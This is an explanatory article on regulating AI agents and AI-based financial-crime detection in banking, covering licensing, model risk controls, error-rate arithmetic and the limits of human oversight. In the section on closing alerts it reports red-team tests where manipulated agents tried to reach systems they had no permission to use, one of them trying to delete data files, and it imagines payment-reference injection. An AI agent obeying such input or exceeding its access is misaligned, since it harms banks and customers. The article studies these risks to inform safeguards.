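In the words of Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, the line "gets crossed when an agent stops giving information and starts acting." This is a useful first approximation, but the list of activities that may need authorisation is wider. Suppose a technology company sells a budgeting app and adds functions one at a time:

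| New function | Activity that may need authorisation |
| --- | --- |
| Collects information from the user's bank accounts | Some information services |
| Promotes a particular loan | Financial promotions |
| Introduces the user to a lender | Credit broking |
| Recommends an investment | Financial advice |
| Pays the user's bills | Payment services |

Only the last function moves money, but each of the others gives the app a new role in the user's finances and might bring the company within the rules. Low autonomy does not by itself exempt the company, because an app that asks the user to approve every bill may still be providing a payment service.

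Calling a company a technology provider does not change whether it needs authorisation, because Parliament decides which activities require it. The boundary between information and advice may be the hardest to apply. A general explanation of pensions is information, but the same explanation may come close to a personal recommendation when it comes from a language model that has access to the user's salary, debts and age. The FCA accepts that this personal context makes the legal questions more complex.

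The FCA may not rely on existing duties indefinitely. In July, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules as agentic banking services grew. The regulator now plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers, alongside the framework for agents that it announced in October.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, took an approach between the American and British ones. In November 2025 it proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents from the start. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. The reliance rating would take into account how autonomous the system is. The OCC later took a similar approach, but Singapore's guidelines are for the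 firms themselves.

### Can banks rely on the frameworks they have?

Two industry responses to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, both from July 2026, argue for using existing frameworks. GFMA argues that many AI risks are familiar risks in a new form. Banks already have rules on data, suppliers, security and privacy, and a parallel set for AI would duplicate them. The refund agent might then need approval from two committees with different criteria. Rules for specific technologies also go out of date quickly, and global banks already face conflicting definitions of basic terms. GFMA adds that a process shouldn't automatically be assumed to be riskier because it uses AI. This is fair, since the employees who handled refunds before the agent also made mistakes.

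JPMorganChase likewise reports that it has had the most success with its existing frameworks, which it adapts where agents create different risks. It wants controls to depend on a system's autonomy, its connections and its effect on the business. Using the same controls for every agent would be excessive for one that only searches internal documents.

Both organisations would benefit from flexible rules, so their concessions deserve more weight than their general support for the status quo. GFMA accepts that some model risk practices may not transfer to generative and agentic AI. For example, banks can't check a language model's training data if the supplier won't disclose it. JPMorganChase calls many controls for agents "nascent" and says it is still building its own framework. The industry's position is therefore that new controls, some of which aren't ready, belong in existing frameworks.

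Critics doubt that banks will fill the gap by themselves. A contributor to American Banker points out that the 2011 guidance gave each model an owner and an independent validator, while agents often work in networks and pass results to one another. The article cites a finding by Galileo AI that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. That figure depends heavily on how the agents were connected, and a bank that checked results each time they passed between agents would presumably do better.

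The same article warns that insurers and suppliers may not cover a bank's losses. Standard insurance wording now lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and suppliers often cap their liability at twelve months of fees. Under such a cap, if a supplier charged the bank $200,000 a year and its faulty update led to $2 million of wrong refunds, the bank could recover at most $200,000 from the supplier.

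After an agent failed at a company called PocketOS, the newsletter writer mhsu2112 called in *9 seconds* for independent reporting of agent accidents and a new framework for the risks that banks take on from outside suppliers. Model risk management has no real equivalent of accident reporting, so a bank learns from its own validation and monitoring but may never hear that the same agent failed at a competitor.

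Survey evidence on how urgent this is is mixed. The Bank of England survey found few firms giving agents much autonomy, which suggests there is still time to adapt. But according to figures from the consulting firm Deloitte, cited by American Banker, nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, and only 21% had a mature way of governing them. These figures cover companies in general, and banks may be better prepared because they have run model inventories for years.

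Both sides think that agents need controls while they are running as well as before launch. They disagree mainly about whether supervisors should require those controls or leave the choice to each bank.

### Which controls carry over?

The answer differs from one control to the next. The table applies the main ones to the refund agent.

| Existing control | Does it carry over? | What the agent changes |
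| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal duties to customers | Yes | Nothing |
| A named person who is responsible | Yes | That person also answers for the agent's tools and permissions |
| Effective challenge | Yes | Challengers need to understand software security as well as statistics |
| Inventory | With changes | It should list permissions, tools, suppliers and level of autonomy |
| Materiality | With changes | It should reflect what the agent may do, including the total value of its actions |
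| Validation before use | With changes | The bank must test the whole workflow and repeat the tests after updates |
| Access controls | With changes | They must check each action as well as each login |
| Checks on suppliers | Only in part | The bank often can't see how the supplier trained or tested the model |
| One-off approval | Not by itself | The agent may change after approval |
| Periodic monitoring | Not by itself | The agent can take thousands of actions between reports |
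| The user as a final check | Only where someone approves | Nobody sees the smaller refunds before payment |

Access controls are probably the most valuable ones to adapt, because they work even when the language model makes a mistake. JPMorganChase wants banks to ask which action is allowed, in what circumstances and on whose authority, as well as who can enter a system. The refund agent might be allowed to pay a refund only into the account that paid the fee. If the payment system enforces this, a customer who tricks the agent with a cleverly worded complaint still can't send the money elsewhere.

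Limits on single actions don't cap total losses, and periodic monitoring won't stop losses from building up between reports. Suppose the agent normally pays 400 refunds a day averaging $40, or $16,000 in total. After an update, it starts paying $100 on every complaint. Customers share the news online, and the next day 3,000 of them complain. The bank loses $300,000 that day, although every refund is within the limit. At that rate, losses could reach $9 million before a monthly report arrives.

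A *circuit breaker*, a control that stops a system automatically when something looks wrong, would deal with this much faster. If the bank set one at $30,000 a day, the agent would stop after 300 of the $100 refunds. JPMorganChase recommends circuit breakers and a way for the agent to hand over its work when it can't continue safely. A bank also needs enough trained staff to take over when the agent stops, or customers with valid complaints will have to wait.

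Supplier checks are harder to fix. Under the April guidance, a bank that can't see an ordinary model's code can study the available information about its design and test how well it performs. The bank can do the same with a language model, but the results may no longer hold after the next update. GFMA wants suppliers to give standard disclosures and prompt notice of material changes, and JPMorganChase wants policymakers to set minimum expectations for them. Meanwhile, the bank could run the same 500 test complaints through the agent every day and investigate if the answers changed. This would reveal many changes, but not their causes, and it would miss problems that the test complaints didn't cover.

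No bank can fully control the risk that AI agents at many banks will fail together. If twenty banks used the same language model for refunds, each might test it properly and still be hit by the same bad update at the same time. GFMA argues that supervisors should treat dependence on a few AI suppliers as a risk to the whole system, because individual banks have little bargaining power and may not be able to switch suppliers.

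The bank would need fewer new controls if the agent could only recommend refunds and employees paid them. The circuit breaker would matter less, because the agent couldn't pay anyone. The bank would still have to repeat its tests after updates and look for customers whom the agent had wrongly recommended refusing. It would also depend on employees to notice a bad recommendation, perhaps after hundreds of good ones.

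## How is AI that detects financial crime regulated at each step?

Most software that detects financial crime at first only flags suspicious payments, and an employee decides what to do about them. The bank then has several more decisions to make, and it can let AI make any of them.

Suppose a café owner receives $9,000 from a stranger and sends it abroad the same afternoon. This could be *money laundering*, which means disguising where criminal money came from. It could be *fraud*, if someone tricked the stranger into paying. Or the café owner may have sold his van and bought another one. The bank's work on the payment could go through seven steps:

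| Step | What AI can do | What an error costs | Must a person decide? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score the payment | Rate how suspicious it looks | The bank misses a crime, or raises a needless alert | No |
| Raise an alert | Send the case to an investigator | The investigator loses time | No |
| Close or escalate the alert | Dismiss the case or pass it on | Nobody looks at a real crime again | No express rule in the EU or US |
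| Draft a suspicious activity report | Write the account of what happened | The authorities receive false or missing facts | No |
| Decide to file the report | Recommend filing, or file | The report names an innocent customer, or a crime goes unreported | The bank is responsible, and EU law gives the task to a compliance officer |
| Hold the payment | Stop or delay it | An innocent customer can't pay, or a victim loses money | No express rule in EU or US money laundering law |
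| Close the account | End the relationship | An innocent customer loses their bank | Yes in the EU from July 2027 |

Detecting fraud and detecting money laundering involve similar steps but pose different problems. A fraud usually has a victim who complains, so the bank soon learns about many of the cases its software missed, but it may never learn about the laundering it missed. A bank often has only seconds to stop a fraudulent payment, whereas it can investigate laundering over several weeks.

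### Scoring payments and raising alerts

An older system might raise an alert whenever more than $5,000 leaves an account within a day of arriving. An AI model can also use information about what the café owner normally earns, where he usually sends money and who else has paid the same recipient. If the software flags him wrongly, an investigator loses some time, and the owner will probably never find out.

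The EU's AI Act puts few duties on AI that detects financial crime. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that AI systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk.

The exception for fraud detection applies only to the entry on credit scoring. If a system checks loan applications for forged payslips and also rates how likely applicants are to repay, the second function is still high-risk. The exception covers only fraud, but banks' software for detecting money laundering doesn't normally need it because Annex III doesn't list that use. Annex III lists some law enforcement uses, but Recital 59 excludes systems used by government units that analyse banks' reports as an administrative task.

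As elsewhere in the AI Act, a system's status does not depend on its autonomy. Software that ranks alerts for an investigator has the same status as software that blocks payments by itself. Software that flags fraudulent benefit claims, however, is high-risk.

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), which applies from 10 July 2027, also limits how banks may use the information they collect under it. These limits are in the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024). Banks may process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, only where this is strictly necessary to prevent money laundering or terrorist financing. They must tell customers that they may process such data, and must not make decisions that lead to discriminatory outcomes. Their procedures for handling data about crimes must distinguish allegations from convictions. They can't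 use any of this information commercially, so the marketing team couldn't use the café owner's suspicion score to decide whether to offer him a loan.

US supervisors used to have a joint statement on applying model risk management to software that detects financial crime. The federal banking agencies and FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the main anti-money-laundering law, issued it in April 2021. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking Agencies Provide Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2021), the statement said that how a bank applied any principle would depend partly on what its models were like and how much it relied on them.

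The banking agencies withdrew the statement in April 2026 along with their older guidance on models. How the new guidance treats an alert system depends on the technology behind it:

- Fixed rules, such as the $5,000 rule above, may no longer count as models, according to Stout's *Modernizing AML Transaction Monitoring Model Risk Management*, an article by a consulting firm. They might then not need full model risk management.
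- Statistical models that monitor transactions or score alerts now get the same treatment as other models that matter greatly to a bank, such as credit models, according to Orman in the trade publication Bank Director.
- Generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance altogether, as the OCC confirmed when it announced the change.

So a bank that replaced its fixed rules with a statistical model would have more validation to do. If it then replaced that model with an AI agent, the guidance would no longer apply, although the agent would probably be harder to test.

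FinCEN seems to want less validation of the models banks use to detect financial crime. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a rule the agency proposed in April to reform banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN shares the industry's concerns about whether model risk principles suit these programmes, and about the burden those principles create. When deciding whether to take enforcement action, it would also count the use of AI in a bank's favour, but only if the tools demonstrate that the bank's programme is effective.

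The proposal would also focus enforcement on significant or systemic failures. This would protect a bank whose investigator misjudges one case, but it might offer less protection when AI makes the mistake, because software tends to repeat an error in every similar case. A faulty setting that made the software ignore every payment to one country, for example, could easily be a systemic failure. The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve had proposed matching requirements in July.

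### Closing or escalating an alert

An investigator looks at the café owner's history and might ask him about the money. If he produces a receipt for the van, the investigator closes the alert. If he doesn't, the investigator passes the alert to a more senior colleague. AI can recommend either outcome, and a bank could let it close the least suspicious alerts by itself.

If the software escalates an alert about innocent activity, a person will review it and can correct the mistake, but if it closes one about a real crime, nobody will look at it again unless something else draws attention to the customer. A bank could therefore let software escalate any number of alerts while still requiring a person to close them.

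Neither EU nor US law expressly requires a person to close an alert. Both make the bank responsible for monitoring its customers and reporting suspicions, however it does the work. In October 2025, FinCEN told institutions that they don't have to document a decision not to file a report. This saves investigators a lot of paperwork, but if software closes an alert without recording why, neither the bank nor an examiner can later check whether the reason was good. A bank that lets AI close alerts should therefore record the reasons anyway.

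Criminals may also try to influence the software. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer where testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A launderer might similarly write a payment reference that causes an agent to treat the payment as innocent. If the agent can only recommend closing the alert, an investigator might still notice the strange wording.

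### Drafting and filing the report

In a *suspicious activity report*, a bank tells the authorities what happened and why it finds it suspicious. In the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, some medium and large institutions say they use generative AI to combine information from several sources and write these reports. They say this saves significant time and makes the reports more consistent, but the consultation report gives no figures.

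Human review doesn't necessarily make AI drafting harmless, because the draft can determine what the reviewer believes. Suppose the software writes that the café owner "could not explain" the payment, when nobody asked him. A reviewer who reads only the draft has no reason to doubt it, and the café owner can't correct it because US law prohibits the bank from telling him that the report exists.

A US bank must generally report suspicious transactions that total at least $5,000 within 30 days of first detecting the relevant facts. The duty applies when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" a connection with crime. The rule doesn't specify which employee must decide, or even that a person must. The manual for US bank examiners describes the decision to file as a subjective judgement and instructs examiners to focus on the bank's decision-making process more than on individual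 decisions.

If a bank's AI model gives a payment a very high score, that score might legally count as "reason to suspect" a crime even though no employee has seen it. A bank with thousands of unread alerts could then be failing to report crimes it already has reason to suspect.

FinCEN's proposed rule would leave open who or what may decide to file a suspicious activity report. It would require a compliance officer based in the US to oversee daily compliance, but that officer wouldn't have to approve each report. *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*, by the consulting firm K2 Integrity, lists changes to suspicious activity reports and the effective use of AI among the reforms that the proposal doesn't cover. The EU's regulation is a little more specific. It makes a firm's compliance officer responsible for sending reports, but it doesn't expressly stop the officer from relying on AI to choose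 which ones to send.

International standards also leave the question open. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the anti-money-laundering standards that most countries follow. Its Recommendation 20 requires financial institutions to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that money comes from crime. The duty is the same whether an employee or a computer first flagged the payment. The FATF puts great weight on results, though. Appel (2026) reports in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the FATF and two other international bodies found in December that the US was falling short against money laundering. That finding makes it harder to argue that US banks can safely have fewer checks on their detection systems, although it isn't about AI.

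A bank loses little by filing too many reports, because US law generally protects it from being sued by the customers it reports. But if banks let software report everything it finds suspicious, law enforcement would have to find the useful reports among thousands of poor ones.

### Holding the payment or closing the account

Customers mostly don't see scores and reports. But if the bank holds the café owner's payment for the new van, he finds out as soon as the seller complains that the money hasn't arrived.

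EU law generally bars a bank from making a payment it suspects involves criminal money until it has reported the suspicion. The US reporting rule doesn't by itself require a bank to stop such a payment, though sanctions law may.

From July 2027, Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks make decisions using automated processes, including AI, on three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its legally required checks on customers. Some decisions must involve "meaningful human intervention" to ensure they are accurate and appropriate. The customer must also be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a suspicious activity report.

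The list of decisions that need human intervention is short. The table applies its wording to some typical cases:

| Decision | Does Article 76(5) require human intervention? |
| --- | --- |
| Refusing to open an account | Yes |
| Closing an account | Yes |
| Refusing a one-off transfer for someone with no account | Yes |
| Requiring more thorough checks on a customer | Yes |
| Requiring less thorough checks on a customer | Yes |
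| Holding a payment from an existing customer's account | Not listed |
| Closing an alert | Not listed |

Oddly, this means the bank would need a person to decide that the café owner must go through more thorough checks, but apparently not to hold his $9,000, which could hurt him more. The need for speed may justify the difference. Article 22 of the GDPR might also protect him if the hold affects him significantly, as even a temporary measure can.

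Banks that let AI update customers' risk ratings can also break this rule without realizing it. If a new rating automatically leads to more or fewer checks on a customer, the bank has made one of the listed decisions, even though changing the rating may seem like an internal matter. The error is easier to overlook when the rating is lowered, because no customer will complain about fewer checks.

Article 76(5) doesn't specify when the person must intervene. A decision that is "subject to" human intervention probably shouldn't take effect until someone has reviewed it. A bank might argue that a prompt review afterwards is enough, but the customer would have no account in the meantime.

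US money laundering rules have no equivalent list. According to Morrison Foerster, five federal agencies clarified in September 2026 that a bank may tell a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud. The bank may also ask what a payment is for or where the money came from, but it must still keep the existence of any suspicious activity report secret. The bank could therefore ask the café owner about the van before deciding anything, and his answer might settle the matter within minutes.

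### One million transactions

The same error rates can be tolerable or very harmful depending on what the software has permission to do. Suppose a bank's software examines 1,000,000 transactions, with these invented rates:

- One transaction in 1,000 is criminal, so there are 1,000 criminal transactions and 999,000 legitimate ones.
- The software flags 90% of the criminal transactions, which is 900, and misses 100.
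- It wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate transactions, which is 19,980.

Only 4.3% of the 20,880 transactions the software flags are criminal, even though it classifies about 98% of all transactions correctly. Legitimate transactions outnumber criminal ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

The next table shows results for the software with three different powers. In the second column of results, the software checks each alert again, using more information about the customer, and closes the ones it classifies as innocent. The calculations assume that this second check has the same error rates as the first, that each human review takes 20 minutes, and that the investigators make no mistakes.

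| | Only flags | Also closes alerts | Blocks every flagged payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal transactions that reach an investigator or that the software stops | 900 | 810 | 900 |
| Criminal transactions missed | 100 | 190 | 100 |
| Legitimate transactions an investigator reviews | 19,980 | About 400 | 19,980, if staff review every block |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 0 | 0 | 19,980 |
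| Investigators' time | 6,960 hours | About 400 hours | 6,960 hours, if staff review every block |

When the software only flags suspicious activity, its false alarms cost the bank money, but most customers won't notice them. A bank with 50 investigators who each work seven hours a day will need about 20 working days to get through the alerts.

Letting the software close alerts cuts the work by about 94% but raises the number of missed crimes from 100 to 190. The real reduction in work would probably be smaller. A payment that looked suspicious in the first check is likely to look suspicious again in the second, so the second check would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

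Once the software blocks payments, its false alarms leave customers waiting in the 20-day queue for their money. It blocks 22 legitimate payments for every criminal one.

Blocking could still be worthwhile if frauds are large enough. If the average criminal payment is $2,000, blocking saves victims up to $1.8 million, or about $90 for each of the 19,980 wrongly blocked payments. Blocking therefore does more good than harm if a wrongly blocked payment costs the people involved less than $90 on average. The cost might be that low for a customer buying shoes, who can use another card, but not for someone who loses a flat because the deposit arrived late.

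The bank can reduce the harm by blocking only the payments with the highest scores:

| | Block every flagged payment | Block only the highest scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal payments stopped | 900 | 600 |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 19,980 | 999 |
| Legitimate payments blocked for each crime stopped | 22 | 1.7 |
| Fraud prevented | $1.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Break-even cost of a wrong block | About $90 | About $1,200 |

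Moving from the strict setting to the loose one stops another 300 crimes, worth $600,000, but blocks another 18,981 legitimate payments. The change is worthwhile only if each legitimate payment blocked costs less than about $32. The bank could use the strict setting for blocking and the loose one for alerts. It would then need a separate approval for each use of the same software, because a setting suitable for alerts may be far too loose for blocking.

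These results depend on how common crime is. If only one transaction in 10,000 were criminal, the same software would flag 90 criminal transactions and 19,998 legitimate ones, or about 222 false alarms for every crime it caught. So a vendor's claim that its software is "98% accurate" means little unless the vendor also gives the crime rate.

### What banks have measured

The best documented recent case is in the Financial Stability Board's June report. A large international bank already used AI to monitor more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and customers' activity in its app. Its staff then spent three months building an AI agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts must approve every new rule before it takes effect.

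The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses were more than 20% lower in the first half of its 2026 financial year than in the same period of 2025, and according to the report, the agent helped reduce them.

This result is encouraging, but the case study compares two periods at one bank and has no control group. Fraudsters may have moved to other banks, or the bank may have improved something else during the year. The case study also doesn't report how many legitimate payments the new rules blocked. A bank can cut fraud by blocking more payments, so the fall in losses is hard to judge without that number.

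The case also shows how "human in the loop" can mislead. The analysts approve the rules but don't review individual payments. If the bank processes 5 million payments a day and one approved rule wrongly stops 0.01% of them, that approval leads to 500 wrong blocks every day. A bank should classify both the agent that writes the rules, which has little autonomy, and the system that applies them, which has a lot.

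The Financial Stability Board identifies six kinds of oversight, and approving every rule is the most hands-on, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Monitoring agents in real time becomes less practical as banks use more of them, since an agent may take hundreds of steps and can go wrong at any of them. The Board suggests people may sometimes need another AI agent to help monitor those steps.

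Evidence on false alarms and missed cases is thinner. The Board's report says that authorities have noted reductions in both, but doesn't say how large they were. In another case in the report, a digital bank extended its facial recognition software to compare the backgrounds of customers' photos. If several supposedly unrelated customers took their photos in the same room, one person may control all their accounts and use them to move criminal money. The software makes its comparisons in seconds, but it has no published error rates. Those rates would matter a lot to flatmates and families, who could be wrongly flagged for opening accounts from the same room.

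Missed laundering is especially hard to measure. In the numerical example, the software leaves 979,120 transactions unflagged, and 100 of them are criminal. An investigator who checked them at random would review about 9,800 to find one missed crime, which would take more than 3,200 hours. Banks therefore tend to measure what they can, such as how many alerts investigators handle. But that number can fall either because the software has improved or because it has stopped flagging crimes.

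Checking closed alerts is much easier. In the example, the software closes 19,670 alerts, of which 90 (about one in 219) are criminal. Checking 500 closed alerts at random would take 167 hours and find about two mistakes on average. About one such check in ten would find none, so a single clean sample doesn't prove that the software is safe.

### Where limited autonomy stops being enough

Existing controls work well enough when AI only scores payments, raises alerts or drafts reports. If it wrongly flags the café owner, an investigator can correct the mistake before it affects the owner. It will miss some crimes, but the fixed rules that banks have used for years do too. The bank needs to test the software and check its drafts against the facts, but these uses don't require a new kind of regulation.

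Once the software closes alerts without human review, it makes the final decision in most cases, and existing controls offer little help in finding its mistakes. The customer has no reason to complain. FinCEN doesn't require a record of why the bank didn't report. Article 76(5) doesn't mention the decision to close an alert, and the AI Act doesn't classify the software as high-risk. The bank is still legally responsible for a missed crime, but that is of little use if nobody discovers the crime.

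Strict controls should start when AI closes alerts, even though blocking payments and closing accounts do more obvious harm, because a wrongly closed alert is harder to discover. A customer whose payment the bank has blocked will usually complain, which can reveal the error, but nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert. Before a bank lets AI close alerts, it should decide which ones the software may never close, record the reason for each closure, and have people check a random sample.

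A bank can also cross this line without noticing if its software only ranks alerts but investigators never reach the bottom of the list. An examiner could find the problem by asking how many alerts are still unopened after 30 days.

The opposing argument is that people already close alerts badly. An investigator who knows that more than 95% of alerts are false may start to dismiss them quickly, whereas repetition doesn't make software less thorough. If a bank could show that its software wrongly closed fewer criminal cases than its investigators did, there would be a strong case for letting it continue. For a fair comparison, the bank would need experts to check a random sample of alerts closed by each, without knowing whether software or an investigator had closed them.

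### Speed and wrongful blocking

Human approval is hardest to arrange for payment holds. An instant payment in euros must arrive within ten seconds, so an investigator who needs 20 minutes can't review it in time. Once a fraudster has moved the money on, the victim may never get it back. Requiring a person to approve every hold would in practice let most frauds through.

Software that can hold a payment should not necessarily be free to refuse it permanently. A hold can be short, and the bank can release the money if the customer explains the payment. The bank in the card fraud case also sends its customers thousands of fraud warnings a day through its app. A warning leaves the decision with the customer, which suits small or uncertain cases. It works less well when a fraudster is on the phone telling the victim to ignore it.

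The Financial Stability Board's final report, published in October 2026, recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A bank could apply this to holds by letting the software stop a payment immediately but requiring a person to review it within an hour if it is large, it pays someone's wages or rent, or the customer objects. The bank would need enough staff to meet that deadline. In the example, reviewing all 1,599 payments blocked on the strict setting would take 533 hours, compared with 6,960 hours on the loose setting.

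The argument from speed is much weaker for closing accounts. The bank rarely needs to close an account within seconds, because it can stop suspicious payments while an investigator looks into the case. And a wrongly closed account can leave the café owner unable to receive his takings or pay his staff, and other banks may be reluctant to accept him.

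## Does human review control the risk?

Many rules rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. From 2027 the EU will require human intervention when a bank uses AI to close a customer's account, and Canada reserves some final decisions for officials. The protection this gives depends on how many mistakes reviewers find. Researchers have tested this with doctors, bankers and recruiters, with mostly discouraging results.

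### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out the human oversight that high-risk systems need. It will cover banks' credit-scoring software from December 2027, but it doesn't cover most software that detects financial crime, which is outside the high-risk tier.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must be proportionate to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, though not whether the system is high-risk. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

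Article 14 then lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| The overseer must be able to | Example: credit scoring at a bank | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories | She has too many cases to watch closely |
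| Stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output | Her training warns her about it | She trusts the score anyway |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what default rate a score of 620 predicts | She has no other evidence about the applicant |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | She can approve someone whom the software would refuse | Her manager discourages overrides |
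| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt it if everyone's score suddenly falls | The bank can't process loans without it |

Article 14 requires people to check individual results in only one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

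Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure whether oversight is effective. A bank could give its overseer all five abilities listed in Article 14 and never find out how many wrong scores she misses.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft goes further by counting oversight as meaningful only if people have the incentive to intervene, as well as the ability and authority. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how many cases she finishes has a reason to click "approve", so the Board suggests rewarding the quality of her decisions. It also wants the staff who monitor a system after launch to be different from those who built it.

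The draft lists six common forms of oversight:

| Form | What people do | The Board's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| AI in the loop | Respond to warnings from software that monitors the system | Automated alerts about performance |
| Human on the loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | A chatbot that passes frustrated customers to staff |
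| Human in command | Set the system's limits and decide how much autonomy it has | AI agents |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Reconsider a decision when a customer appeals | Loan refusals |

A firm can combine these. For AI agents that make payments, the Financial Stability Board suggests requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, or having staff make the payment themselves. Firms should also investigate when reviewers approve everything an agent recommends, and when they often overrule it, because frequent overruling may mean the agent has a serious problem.

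The final version, published in October, is also voluntary, but The Express Tribune reports that the Board strengthened its advice on agents. The Board now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, and for the risk-based triggers that could apply to payment holds. A trigger is easier to enforce than a general duty of appropriate oversight. For example, if a bank's policy requires an agent to stop before paying any new recipient more than $10,000, an examiner can check whether it stopped.

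The Board also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms, as they used more agents, could adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The comparison has some appeal, since an employee has a manager, limited access and regular reviews. In the final version, the Board instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

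A manager who sees a new employee handle ten difficult cases well can reasonably trust them with easy ones, but an AI agent might handle the same ten cases well and then get an easy one wrong in a way no employee would. A reviewer's experience with people is therefore a poor guide to which of the agent's decisions she should check.

### What researchers have found

Green (2022) examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He wanted agencies to provide evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to open that evidence to public review.

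*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a later meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, found more mixed results. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the AI.

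For a bank, this suggests that a reviewer adds most when she has information the software lacks, such as what the customer said on the phone. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about today's agents. They also measured average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevents one disastrous payment.

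The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still had an effect.

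In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to overrule AI. Participants might take more care with real applicants than they did in the experiment. But they were working in their own professions, so the result is more relevant to banks than a test on students would be.

People also choose to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports, from usage records of its programming agent Claude Code, that newer users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring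 the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). That may be sensible for programmers, who can usually undo a change to code, but it would be riskier for someone supervising payments. The figures don't show how many of the agent's mistakes either group caught.

### Four reasons why reviewers miss mistakes

**Automation bias** can lead reviewers to accept a mistake because it came from a computer, even when they have the time and knowledge to find it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the others received only correct advice. The doctors who saw errors scored 73% on average and the others 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was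 14 percentage points.

All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to assess its output critically, so the result casts doubt on the part of Article 14 that relies on overseers being aware of automation bias. But the trial doesn't show how much harm the bad advice did by itself, because the doctors who received it also didn't get good advice in those three cases.

People who rely on AI may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the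 fall.

Unlike automation bias, deskilling is most serious when the AI is switched off. In a response to the Financial Stability Board's draft, AI Standards Lab said that deskilling challenges the assumption that staff can take over manually. DIGIT reports that the final version includes deskilling among the risks of AI. A bank could reduce the risk by having its investigators work through some alerts without AI, which would also show whether they still can.

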